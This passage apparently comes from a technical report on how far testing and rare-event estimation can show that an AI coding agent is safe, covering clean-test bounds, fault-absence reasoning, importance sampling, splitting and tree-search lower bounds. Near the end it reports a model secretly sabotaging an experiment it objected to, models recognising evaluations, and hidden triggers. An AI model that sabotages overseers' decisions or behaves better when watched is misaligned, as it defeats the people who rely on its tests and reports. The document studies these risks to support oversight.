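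They thought few systems would benefit. The engineer cannot choose how often a flight-control system receives inputs. Slow systems usually do more work on each input, so R grows as K falls. Someone also has to determine whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

### How far cheap parallel runs help

One of these obstacles does not apply to AI models, because all copies of a model are identical and a developer with enough computers can run thousands at once. If the runs are independent, 10,000 copies running for an hour provide as much evidence as one copy running for 10,000 hours.

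Suppose each of the coding agent's tasks takes ten minutes. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, the developer needs 3 million clean runs, which would take one copy of the agent 57 years, or 10,000 copies about two days. A large developer has enough computing power for this, since OpenAI's internal coding agents have already made more runs than that.

Judging the runs is harder. If a person needed five minutes to check each one, 3 million runs would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. In practice another program has to do most of the judging, and its errors limit what the record can show. The developer also needs 3 million tasks that differ from one another as much as customers' tasks do.

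Running copies in parallel speeds up use as well as testing. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that are tested much faster than they are used, but the coding agent's customers can also run thousands of copies at once. If the developer can test the agent only as fast as customers run it, showing that customers should expect at most one harmful act a month will take three months of clean tests, however cheap each run is.

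Even with thousands of copies running in parallel, testing would take far too long to show that catastrophic harm is rare enough. In the safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the limit for a mass-casualty event is one in ten million per year. The coding agent will make 120 million runs a year. If each run were a separate opportunity for such an event, the failure rate would have to be below about 1 in 10^15, and showing this would take about 3.6 × 10^15 clean runs. At ten minutes a run, ten thousand copies would need almost seven million years to complete them.

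The exception does fit an AI system that people consult rarely but on important matters. A system that reviews a plant's safety settings once a day for ten years would do 3,650 reviews. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, its failure rate must be below about 1 in 365,000. The developer could show this at 95% confidence with 1.1 million clean tests, which 10,000 copies could finish in under a day if each test took ten minutes. The hard part would be making the simulated plant realistic enough.

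### Predicting as far ahead as the record goes back

People who depend on a system often care less about its failure rate than about whether it will run for a given period without failing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini addressed this question in a 1993 paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*. Littlewood summarizes the result as follows: after a system has run for some time without failing, one can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same time again without failing.

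The starting belief that treats all failure rates as equally likely leads to the same result. Averaging over those rates, the chance of n clean runs is the integral of (1 − p)^n from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean runs is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more clean runs after n:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this is almost exactly one half. After 30,000 clean tests, the coding agent has a 50% chance of getting through another 30,000 runs without harm. Its chance of getting through its first month of 10 million runs is 0.3%.

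The developer might object that 0.3% is far too low for an agent that skilled people built with care. The starting belief doesn't take their work into account. Before any tests, it puts the average failure rate at one half and assigns zero probability to the agent having no relevant fault. Using evidence about how the agent was built, or what inspectors found inside it, requires a different starting belief.

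### Belief that there is no fault

Safety standards for critical software specify development methods and checks. But Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, find no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of these precautions will bring the failure rate below a particular number. The precautions are meant to keep faults out, so they are more naturally treated as evidence that the software has none. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, had earlier drawn this contrast between estimates of a failure rate and evidence of perfection.

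The *probability of fault absence* is the degree of belief that a system contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. A system with no such fault has a failure rate of zero under the conditions the claim covers. Someone who is 90% sure of fault absence can therefore be at least 90% sure that the system will complete any number of runs under those conditions without that failure. To be equally sure about 10,000 runs from a failure rate alone, they would have to show a rate of about 1 in 100,000.

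A 90% probability that a system has no faults would not, on its own, reassure most people, because in the other 10% of cases the system might fail constantly. Strigini and Povyakalo expect that regulators would not accept such a claim for an aircraft without evidence that any remaining fault rarely causes a failure. Testing can supply that evidence, because an agent with a fault that caused a failure in 1% of runs would have practically no chance of passing 30,000 tests. If an agent passes them all, any remaining fault almost certainly causes failures less often than that.

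### The conservative calculation

Combining the two kinds of evidence seems to require knowing how often a faulty agent would do harm, which nobody knows. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this problem by using the least favorable starting beliefs compatible with what the assessor can defend. Here, the assessor defends only P₀, the probability that the agent has no faults.

Suppose for a moment that a faulty agent would have a known failure rate q. An agent without a fault passes every test, and a faulty one passes n tests with probability (1 − q)^n. The overall chances of a clean record are then:

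P(n clean runs) = P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^n

P(n + m clean runs) = P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(n+m)

Dividing the lower line by the upper one gives S, the chance that an agent with n clean tests will get through m more runs:

S = [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^n].

The assessor now looks for the value of q that minimizes S. If q is close to 1, a few clean tests are enough to show that the fault is absent, and S is close to 1. If q is close to 0, the fault hardly ever does harm, and S is again close to 1. S is smallest in between, where the fault causes failures rarely enough for the tests to miss it but often enough to do harm later.

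Strigini and Povyakalo prove that S cannot fall below its lowest value for a single q, whatever the assessor believes about the failure rate of a faulty agent. Compared with a single q that gives the same chance of passing the tests, a spread of belief over many values includes some lower rates, which make survival afterward more likely.

For the coding agent, let P₀ be 90% and n be 30,000. The developer wants to know the chance of another 30,000 clean runs, so m equals n. Write y for (1 − q)^n, the chance that a faulty agent passes the tests. The expression becomes

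S = (0.9 + 0.1y²) / (0.9 + 0.1y).

At its lowest point, S also equals (1 + m/n)(1 − q)^m, a relation that Salako and Muhammad derive for a wider class of problems. Here that is 2y. Setting the two expressions for S equal gives y² + 18y − 9 = 0, so y is about 0.487 and S about 0.974. The agent therefore has at least a 97% chance of getting through another 30,000 runs. The least favorable failure rate is about 1 in 42,000, at which a faulty agent has a roughly even chance of passing the tests.

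For 10 million further runs, the same method gives only a 90.2% chance that none does harm. The least favorable failure rate is now about 1 in 1.7 million. A faulty agent with that rate would pass the tests 98% of the time and then do harm about six times, on average, in its first month. The 30,000 tests raised the chance of no harm only from 90% to 90.2%, so nearly all of it comes from the starting belief. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3.2 million clean tests.

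| Starting belief | Chance of 30,000 more clean runs | Chance of 10 million more clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 50% | 0.3% |
| 50% sure of fault absence | at least 83% | at least 51% |
| 90% sure of fault absence | at least 97% | at least 90% |
| 99% sure of fault absence | at least 99.7% | at least 99% |

For a month of use, the figures in the lower three rows are almost the same as the starting beliefs. Two assessors who read the same test record but start with different beliefs will still disagree about the first month almost as much as they did before the tests.

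The least favorable rate is 1 in 42,000 for the shorter period and 1 in 1.7 million for the longer, so an assessor has to repeat the calculation for each new question. Salako and Muhammad also show that the number of clean tests needed can depend heavily on filling in beliefs that nobody has defended. In their example, an assessor who treats all rates as equally likely needs 4,602 clean tests. An assessor who accepts only what that belief implies about three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each, needs about 39,000 to 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

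A single failure invalidates the argument because it proves that the agent has a fault. An assessor who has defended no other belief about the agent's failure rate must then assume the worst possible rate. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, people normally withdraw it, look for the cause and build a new safety case for the repaired version.

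In the earlier result, a long clean record eventually lowered confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that confidence no longer collapses when the assessor allows that the system may have no faults, because a faultless system is a good explanation for an endless clean record. Confidence still does not reach certainty, because the assessor cannot determine from more clean tests whether the system is faultless or the tests merely repeat one another. With a 90% belief that the system has no faults and a 5% belief that the tests are positively correlated, their formula gives a limit of about 95%.

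### What could justify the belief for a neural network

Engineers developed this approach for systems simple enough that careful checking might find every fault. One of Salako and Zhao's examples is a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure is free of faults. For self-driving cars, they instead assume a failure rate above zero, because the software relies on machine learning and, in their view, cannot be expected to be fault-free.

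A language model that samples its answers draws each token from a softmax distribution, which gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the surrounding software discards unlikely tokens or blocks the harmful act, every harmful answer the model could write has some chance of appearing, so the failure rate is above zero, though it may be extremely small.

Strigini and Povyakalo offer a weaker claim that might fit better. They call it "quasi-fault-freeness", meaning that the failure rate is so close to zero that it makes little difference over the period in question. If the developer is 90% sure that the coding agent's rate is at most one in a billion, the chance of a clean first month is at least about 89%, almost as good as before. If the developer can say only that the rate is at most one in 10 million, that minimum drops to about 33%. The developer would need strong grounds for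 being 90% sure of a rate far below anything that its own tests could show.

The record of earlier products from the same process is one source of evidence. If each earlier model counts as a single trial, the (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) formula shows roughly how many sound models are needed. After eight sound models in a row, the chance that the next is sound is 9/10. But the developer would have to know that all eight were sound, and showing that a model's failure rate is below one in a billion takes 3 billion clean runs, with a judge that misses no failures. Popular models handle billions of queries, but nobody checks all the answers that carefully. A new model may also differ from its predecessors in size, training data and training method, which weakens the comparison.

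Inspection is another possible source of evidence, if the developer knows how often it finds the faults that exist. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a hidden trigger, and inspectors who catch 80% of such triggers find none. The developer's confidence that there is no trigger should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%. For it to reach 90%, the inspectors would have to catch about 89% of triggers. The developer could estimate the catch rate by planting triggers in other models and asking inspectors to find them, although triggers that arise by accident in training may be harder to find. The result would also apply only to hidden triggers, and the agent could still do harm in other ways.

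Expert judgment alone is a weak basis for such a number. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly where they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters do. Assessors of very reliable software seldom get that feedback. The standards they rely on are hard to evaluate for the same reason. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, points out that software of the required quality should show no faults in final checks and no failures in use, so researchers cannot measure how far a standard reduces either. He proposes experiments to test the theory that links confidence that software has no faults to predictions that it will run without failure.

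A developer has a better chance of defending a claim of no faults for a small program around the model, such as one that denies the agent permission to delete customers' data. Engineers may be able to read the whole program or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Littlewood warns that proofs can contain mistakes and that a specification may not capture what people need, so the developer should still not be certain. The claim would also cover only the deletions that this program controls. If the agent can still send a password to an outsider, the developer's evidence about that harm is the 30,000 clean tests and the bound of 1 in 10,000.

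## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

A clean test shows only that the model did not fail on that attempt, but the software that runs a language model also computes the probability of every token the model might write next. Researchers use these probabilities, along with the model's internal activity, to estimate failure rates far below 3/n, the lowest rate that n clean tests can rule out.

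Much of this work relies on *query-level risk*, the probability that one fixed input, sampled repeatedly, produces the harmful output. This is q(x) in the earlier formula p = Σ P(x) q(x), where x is now a prompt. To calculate the failure rate p, a developer needs to know how q(x) varies between prompts and how often each prompt comes up in use. To estimate rarer failures than plain sampling can, each method adds an assumption that plain sampling does not need.

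### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A few prompts often account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how risky the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than they test. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a modest number of prompts, say 1,000, from the kind that users will send.
2. Measure the query-level risk r of each prompt.
3. Convert each r to a score, −log(−log r), which rises with the risk.
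4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a rarer prompt, such as the riskiest in 100,000, and convert its score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the line is straight if that shape is the Gumbel distribution. In that case, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log r for the worst prompt by a constant factor.

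Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the riskiest has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing harm and the tenth-riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance. The tenth-riskiest is roughly what the worst prompt would be in a sample of 100, so a tenfold increase in prompts has taken the exponent of the worst prompt's probability from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. If that factor holds, another tenfold increase takes the exponent to about −2.7, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should produce harm about 0.2% of the time. The forecast is 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million. Running each of the original 1,000 prompts once would probably have produced no harm.

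Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each. Measuring the full risk of a prompt takes many sampled answers, so in most experiments they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

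| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the worst prompt's risk | 1.7 powers of ten | 2.4 powers of ten |
| Forecasts of the worst prompt's risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the share of prompts above a risk threshold | about 0.8 powers of ten | 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten |
| Average error in the chance of any harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 powers of ten | 2.5 powers of ten |

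The log-normal model does badly because the many ordinary prompts determine its shape, while the risk comes from the few extreme ones. Its forecasts also underestimate the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it because a developer who relies on them will feel safer than they should.

Forecasts from the line through the top ten came within a factor of ten of the worst prompt's true risk 72% of the time. Among misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% did. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

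In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues measured risk by sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 per prompt. In three cases out of four, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's risk would exceed 50%. They also tried it on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and resisting shutdown. Its forecasts there were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. A model's choice on such a question may not match what it would do when acting freely.

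This method reduces ignorance about untested prompts that resemble the tested ones, but it assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the tested prompts. Jones and colleagues could check this assumption only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than their test sets, because a check at real scale would require millions or billions of queries. They also assumed that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the tests, and an attacker who adapts to the model would violate that assumption.

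The assumption about the tail's shape would fail badly for the coding agent with a hidden trigger. If the agent is safe except when it encounters one version of a library, its risk jumps from zero to one rather than rising gradually across tasks, and the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary tasks would not reveal it.

### Sampling from a model altered to fail

A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one particular harmful sentence only roughly measures a prompt's risk. Angell and colleagues estimate the risk itself with *importance sampling*. They sample from a process that makes the rare event more common, then reweight the results to correct for this.

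For a fixed prompt x, let π(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y, and g(y) the probability that an altered, less safe version gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if a judge, usually another model, labels the answer harmful, and 0 otherwise. After drawing k answers from the altered version, the researcher calculates

q(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) π(yᵢ) / g(yᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the altered version gives the same answer once in ten. Out of 1,000 answers from the altered version, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer, because the original model gives that answer 10,000 times less often. These add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000. Sampling the original model directly would have taken about 100,000 answers to find one case.

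Angell and colleagues made the altered version by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity as it writes. They steered it toward patterns associated with harmful answers. They also blended the altered model's token probabilities with those of the original, because the weights π/g become very uneven when the two models differ too much.

The method's estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed most where the behavior was rarest.

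The saving matters because small risks were common. All five models that Angell and colleagues tested showed the rise described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, when each harmful request got 10,000 sampled answers instead of one.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
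| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples the order reversed.

The risk also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the risk by several powers of ten. For one request about promoting prejudice, Phi-4's risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users chose equally among the 26 versions, the rate of harm would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original's rate. A developer who measured the risk precisely for the original wording would still know little about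 the risk from the topic.

When estimating the risk of a single prompt takes little compute, a developer can do it for many prompts. If a share F of prompts has a risk below some threshold, the chance that n new prompts all stay below it is Fⁿ. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the highest risk among the rest. This test was fairly easy because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every unseen prompt closely resembled some they had measured.

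#### When the altered model fails differently

Importance sampling reduces ignorance about the risk of a given prompt. It assumes that the altered version produces every kind of failure found in the original often enough to appear in the sample.

Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, A with probability one in 100,000 and B with probability one in 10,000. The altered version gives A once in ten answers but B only once in a million. A sample of 1,000 answers from the altered version will contain about 100 A answers and almost certainly no B answers, so the researcher will report a risk of about one in 100,000. The true risk is eleven times higher. In about one attempt in a thousand, a B answer appears, and its weight is so large that the estimate rises to 10%. The method is correct on average over many attempts, but most researchers will make only one and so will probably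 underestimate the risk.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured this coverage directly in *PosteriorBench*. They drew 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a small model, which gave them large samples of its real failures. These were mostly mild failures that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, with rates from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. They then checked how closely the failures of various altered models resembled the real ones.

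No method produced realistic failures with little computing. Steering and special instructions needed little, but their failures stayed far from the real ones however much computing the researchers used. In one swearing task, a steered model produced something close to gibberish with a swear word in it. Fine-tuning a model on real failures eventually worked better, but only after about a million runs of the model. Most of those runs went to searching for rare failures, which importance sampling is supposed to make unnecessary. Altered models whose failures were closer to the real ones also gave more accurate estimates of the failure rate.

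These results do not contradict those of Angell and colleagues, who mostly studied harmful answers that safety training normally suppresses. Xun and colleagues found that steering's success depended more on the behavior than on its rarity. A developer should therefore check an altered model against brute-force sampling for each behavior, at rates high enough for brute force to work. Below those rates, the developer has to assume that the coverage remains adequate.

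The judge's errors also limit the method, because the formula estimates how often the judge would label an answer harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, an accurate estimate will be about one in 10,000 or higher, even for a model that never does harm. As with clean tests, the estimate also omits any kind of harm the judge never recognizes. More samples fix neither problem. Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error and warn that a capable enough misaligned system could do harm that the judge misses. Their method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers often lack.

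### Reaching a failure in stages

Earlier work treats the prompt, instead of the answer, as the source of chance. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named the problem *low probability estimation*. They studied small models that always output the most probable token, so all the randomness came from inputs drawn from a stated distribution. They tried importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the rare output, and activation extrapolation, which fitted a probability distribution to the model's output scores and used its tail to estimate the rare output's probability. Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

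Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and found weaknesses in both approaches when the target's probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The search for inputs often found none that produced the target, which gave an estimate of zero. The best extrapolation method tended to overestimate the probability. It recombined parts of observed internal states as if the parts varied independently, which they do not.

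Parulekar and Liu's alternative is *multilevel splitting*, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level).

The procedure generates a population of random cases and scores each one by how close it is to failing. The software sets the first level so that a fixed share of the cases, say a tenth, score above it. It discards the rest, copies the survivors to restore the original population size, and changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. Then it sets a higher level and repeats the process. Nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. With a population of 1,000 and one round of changes per stage, this takes thousands of cases, whereas plain sampling would need a billion on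 average to find one failure.

In Parulekar and Liu's version, each case is a set of numbers describing the model's internal state just before it chooses a token. The score measures how far the target token is behind the leading one. They work with internal states because software can change numbers in small steps, which is hard to do with words.

#### Why the best estimator depends on the cost of errors

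Parulekar and Liu compared the methods using different penalties for wrong estimates. Some penalties were about the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high, and others were larger for the low one. Under the roughly symmetric penalties, splitting mostly did better than extrapolation, though the two nearly tied on one of the three models under one of these penalties. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation did better because its estimates tended to be too high.

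One of the lopsided penalties, the Itakura–Saito loss, is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate of one tenth of the truth and 1.4 for an estimate of ten times the truth. For errors of a factor of 100, the penalties are 94 and 3.6. A method that occasionally produces estimates that are far too low will therefore do worse than one whose estimates are always somewhat too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so Parulekar and Liu designed a similar one that stays finite.

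The method that errs on the high side may be a reasonable choice for deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but it may be less suitable for deciding which of 500 suspected faults to investigate first, because false alarms would waste the time available. A safety case should state which kind of estimator the developer used, since a reader could otherwise mistake a deliberately cautious figure for a best guess, or the reverse.

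Splitting reduces ignorance about how often a model produces a specified output over a specified distribution of inputs. It assumes that the score tracks gradual progress towards failure. This version also assumes that a fitted curve describes the model's internal states well, and some of the states it reaches may not correspond to any text a person could type. The models tested had only one to four layers, the inputs were random strings of tokens, and the "failure" was a single token. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as a way of estimating risk, not certifying safety.

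Even the benchmark's "true" values depend partly on chance, because they are estimated from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. An event with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in a sample of that size, so the standard error of its estimated probability is about 48% of the probability itself.

#### Two methods from autumn 2026

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to answers as the model writes them. The software pauses at intervals, sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies the promising ones and drops some of the others, adjusting their weights so the total probability stays the same. The original model writes all the text, so there is no altered version whose design could make it miss a kind of failure. The estimate is correct on average however the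 software groups the answers.

The method still needs good grouping to be efficient. In a test with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, each sample drawn with the best grouping was worth about two plain samples. Each was worth only 0.38 plain samples with grouping by the harm score alone, and 0.18 with random grouping, so both did worse than no grouping. The method also works better when the definition of harm changes. After Liu and colleagues widened the definition, they reused the old samples and got estimates within about 14% of the reference, while reused samples from two methods with altered models gave estimates about 60% too low.

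Outside testers who can see only a model's answers could use the method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It applies splitting to prompts, which it builds from random numbers using a second model's vocabulary. They studied answers that run past a length limit, usually 20,000 tokens, and answers that repeat themselves endlessly. Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 queries. The rate of overlong answers was about 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its higher reasoning setting.

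These rates depend on an arbitrary choice of input distribution. When Eshra and colleagues changed the second model, which changed the mix of prompts, some estimates moved by up to a factor of 100. One Nemotron model ran on too long for 54.5% of prompts under one mix and 0.9% under another. Each figure is correct for its own mix. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their numbers for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often real users would see the behavior.

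### Lower bounds with a guarantee

The estimates from all of these methods could be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a lower bound on the risk of a given prompt, which holds provided that the judge is right.

They treat the possible answers as a tree. Each possible first token is a branch from the trunk, each second token is a branch from the first, and so on, with probabilities supplied by the model. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that text. Once a partial answer is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful too, so the search can stop there and add the probability of that partial answer to the total.

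Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of opening with a certain phrase, and then a 30% chance of continuing into something harmful. That path contributes 0.03% to the risk of a harmful answer. A second path, with chances of 0.01% and 50%, contributes another 0.005%. The total risk is therefore at least 0.035%, whatever the unexplored branches contain. To find such paths quickly, Nazeri and colleagues follow internal signals associated with harmful answers. If the signals are poor guides to harm, the search finds less of it and gives a lower bound that is further below the true risk but still valid.

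In one experiment with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, each method could generate about 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling produced no harmful answers, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 5.2% for the risk. The tree search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. For Phi-4 and a different prompt, the sampling interval was 0 to 26%, and the tree search gave a lower bound of about 2 in 100 trillion.

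These lower bounds can show that a system exceeds a risk limit, but not that it meets one. If the limit for the Llama prompt were one in 10 million, the model would have failed, because the total probability of the harmful branches already found is higher than that. The tiny figure for Phi-4 does not show that the model met the same limit, since unexplored branches could be harmful. In principle, the same tree could also give an upper bound on the risk, equal to one minus the total probability of the answers known to be harmless. But there are so many possible answers that a practical search would usually leave most of the probability unaccounted for, and the upper bound would be close to one. To show that the risk is below the limit, the developer has to go back to random sampling and the 3/n bound, or to some other kind of evidence.

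The search reduces ignorance about whether a prompt's risk is above zero and, if so, its minimum size. Unlike importance sampling, it needs no assumption about coverage, but it depends on the judge. In several experiments the judge was a list of keywords, which could flag an answer that used one of them harmlessly. The guarantee also covers only one prompt. If one run in a million uses that prompt, a lower bound of 4 in 10 million on its risk adds only 4 in 10 trillion to the lower bound on the overall failure rate.

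### From single answers to agents

The experiments so far concern single answers, many of them short, whereas the coding agent may take dozens of steps on a task. Angell and colleagues explain how importance sampling could extend to longer exchanges by multiplying the ratios π/g from every turn and using a simulator to play the user, but they have not yet tried it.

Long runs make the weights harder to control. If the altered agent is 20% more likely than the original to take each of 50 steps that lead to a harmful act, that run has a weight of about 1/9,100. A run that reached the same act by steps equally likely for both agents would have a weight of 1, so a few unusual runs could determine the whole estimate. Xun and colleagues saw a related effect in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method matched the real failures less well than it had with short answers, partly because differences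 between models add up over longer text.

Splitting avoids these weights but needs a measure of progress toward the failure. Many harmful acts have no such measure. As Xun and colleagues point out, an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. For the coding agent, the developer might score how much access the agent has gained or how close a command comes to deleting customers' files. Such a score would work for harm that builds up through near misses, but not for an agent that behaves normally until it deletes everything in one command.

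As a simpler first step, the developer could use some of its budget to rerun the 100 tasks on which the agent's behavior was most worrying, 1,000 times each. This would show whether the agent is safe on those tasks or was just lucky. These 100,000 runs would not be a fair sample of customers' tasks, so the developer could not add them to the 30,000 in the 3/n formula. But a single harmful act among them would show that the agent's failure rate is above zero, and the developer would know which task to study.

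## Doubts that more testing does not remove

With unlimited computing power, the coding agent's developer could run enough tests to make the bound 3/n as low as it liked, but some doubts about the agent would not shrink at all. A test can distinguish two hypotheses only if they predict different results. A safe agent and an agent that does harm only in situations missing from the tests will produce the same clean record, however many tests the developer runs.

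Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let A be the hypothesis that the agent has a certain flaw and B the hypothesis that it does not. Then

odds of A against B after the tests = odds before the tests × P(record | A) / P(record | B).

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has the library flaw from the earlier example and a 95% chance that it is safe, so the odds of a flaw are 5 to 95. If no test includes the library version that makes a flawed agent delete the wrong files, a flawed agent is exactly as likely to pass as a sound one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability of a flaw is still 5% after 30,000 clean tests, or any other number.

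The belief falls only if some tests include that version, as the table shows.

| Clean tests | Chance that a flawed agent passes them all | Belief in the flaw afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000, none with the library version | 100% | 5% |
| 30,000, each with a one-in-a-million chance of including it | 97% | 4.9% |
| 30,000, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of including it | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1, with the library version installed on purpose | 0% | 0% |

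Clean tests can even slightly raise the developer's belief in the library flaw, by ruling out alternatives. Suppose the developer also gives a 10% probability to an ordinary fault that causes harm in 1% of runs, which leaves 85% for a sound agent. After 30,000 clean tests, the ordinary fault is practically impossible, and the belief in the library flaw rises from 5% to 5/90, or about 5.6%. The tests were still worth running because they reduced the total probability of a flaw from 15% to about 5.6%, but nearly all of the remaining doubt is about the library flaw, which these tests cannot find.

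### The floor set by untested conditions

The developer may not be able to name the missing situation. It can still work out how much harm untested situations could cause. Let s be the share of use that is unlike anything in the tests, and u the upper bound on the failure rate that the tests support for the rest. In the worst case, the agent does harm every time it is in an untested situation, so

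failure rate in use ≤ (1 − s)u + s.

For the coding agent, u is 1 in 10,000. If s is 1 in 1,000, the bound on the failure rate in use is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the test bound. More tests can lower u but not s, so even with infinitely many clean tests the bound would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the original test bound. At 10 million runs a month, that allows 10,000 harmful acts. To promise at most one harmful act a month on this basis, the developer would have to show that no more than one run a month falls outside what it tested.

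Estimating s requires a separate sample. The developer could run a trial with a few customers, draw 3,000 of their tasks at random and ask reviewers whether each one resembles some test. If all 3,000 do, then by the 3/n formula s is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. With two bounds at 95% confidence each, the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold. But the reviewers might miss differences that affect the agent's performance, such as a different library version in two tasks that otherwise look identical.

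The worst case is often too pessimistic, and knowing a little about the untested share can improve the bound a great deal. Suppose a separate program blocks at least 99% of harmful acts in any situation, so that the failure rate in untested conditions is at most 1%. The bound becomes 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1 in 9,100, which is only slightly worse than the test bound. The developer would need good evidence that the program blocks at least 99% of harmful acts, even in situations that nobody has tried.

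Small changes to a scenario may matter as much as new kinds of task. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in simulated workplaces to look for serious misbehavior. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in 20 runs each. For each of those ten models, 20 runs without sabotage rule out only rates above about 14%, and only in this scenario. The researchers had adjusted the scenario's details while testing a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they did not find the version that would make it misbehave.

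### Models that recognize tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If the model also behaves better in tests than in use, a record without failures is weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose the coding agent recognizes 90% of the tests and never does harm in those. Only the other 3,000 tests are then evidence about what it does when it believes a task is real, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognizes every test, the tests provide no bound.

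Current models recognize tests fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

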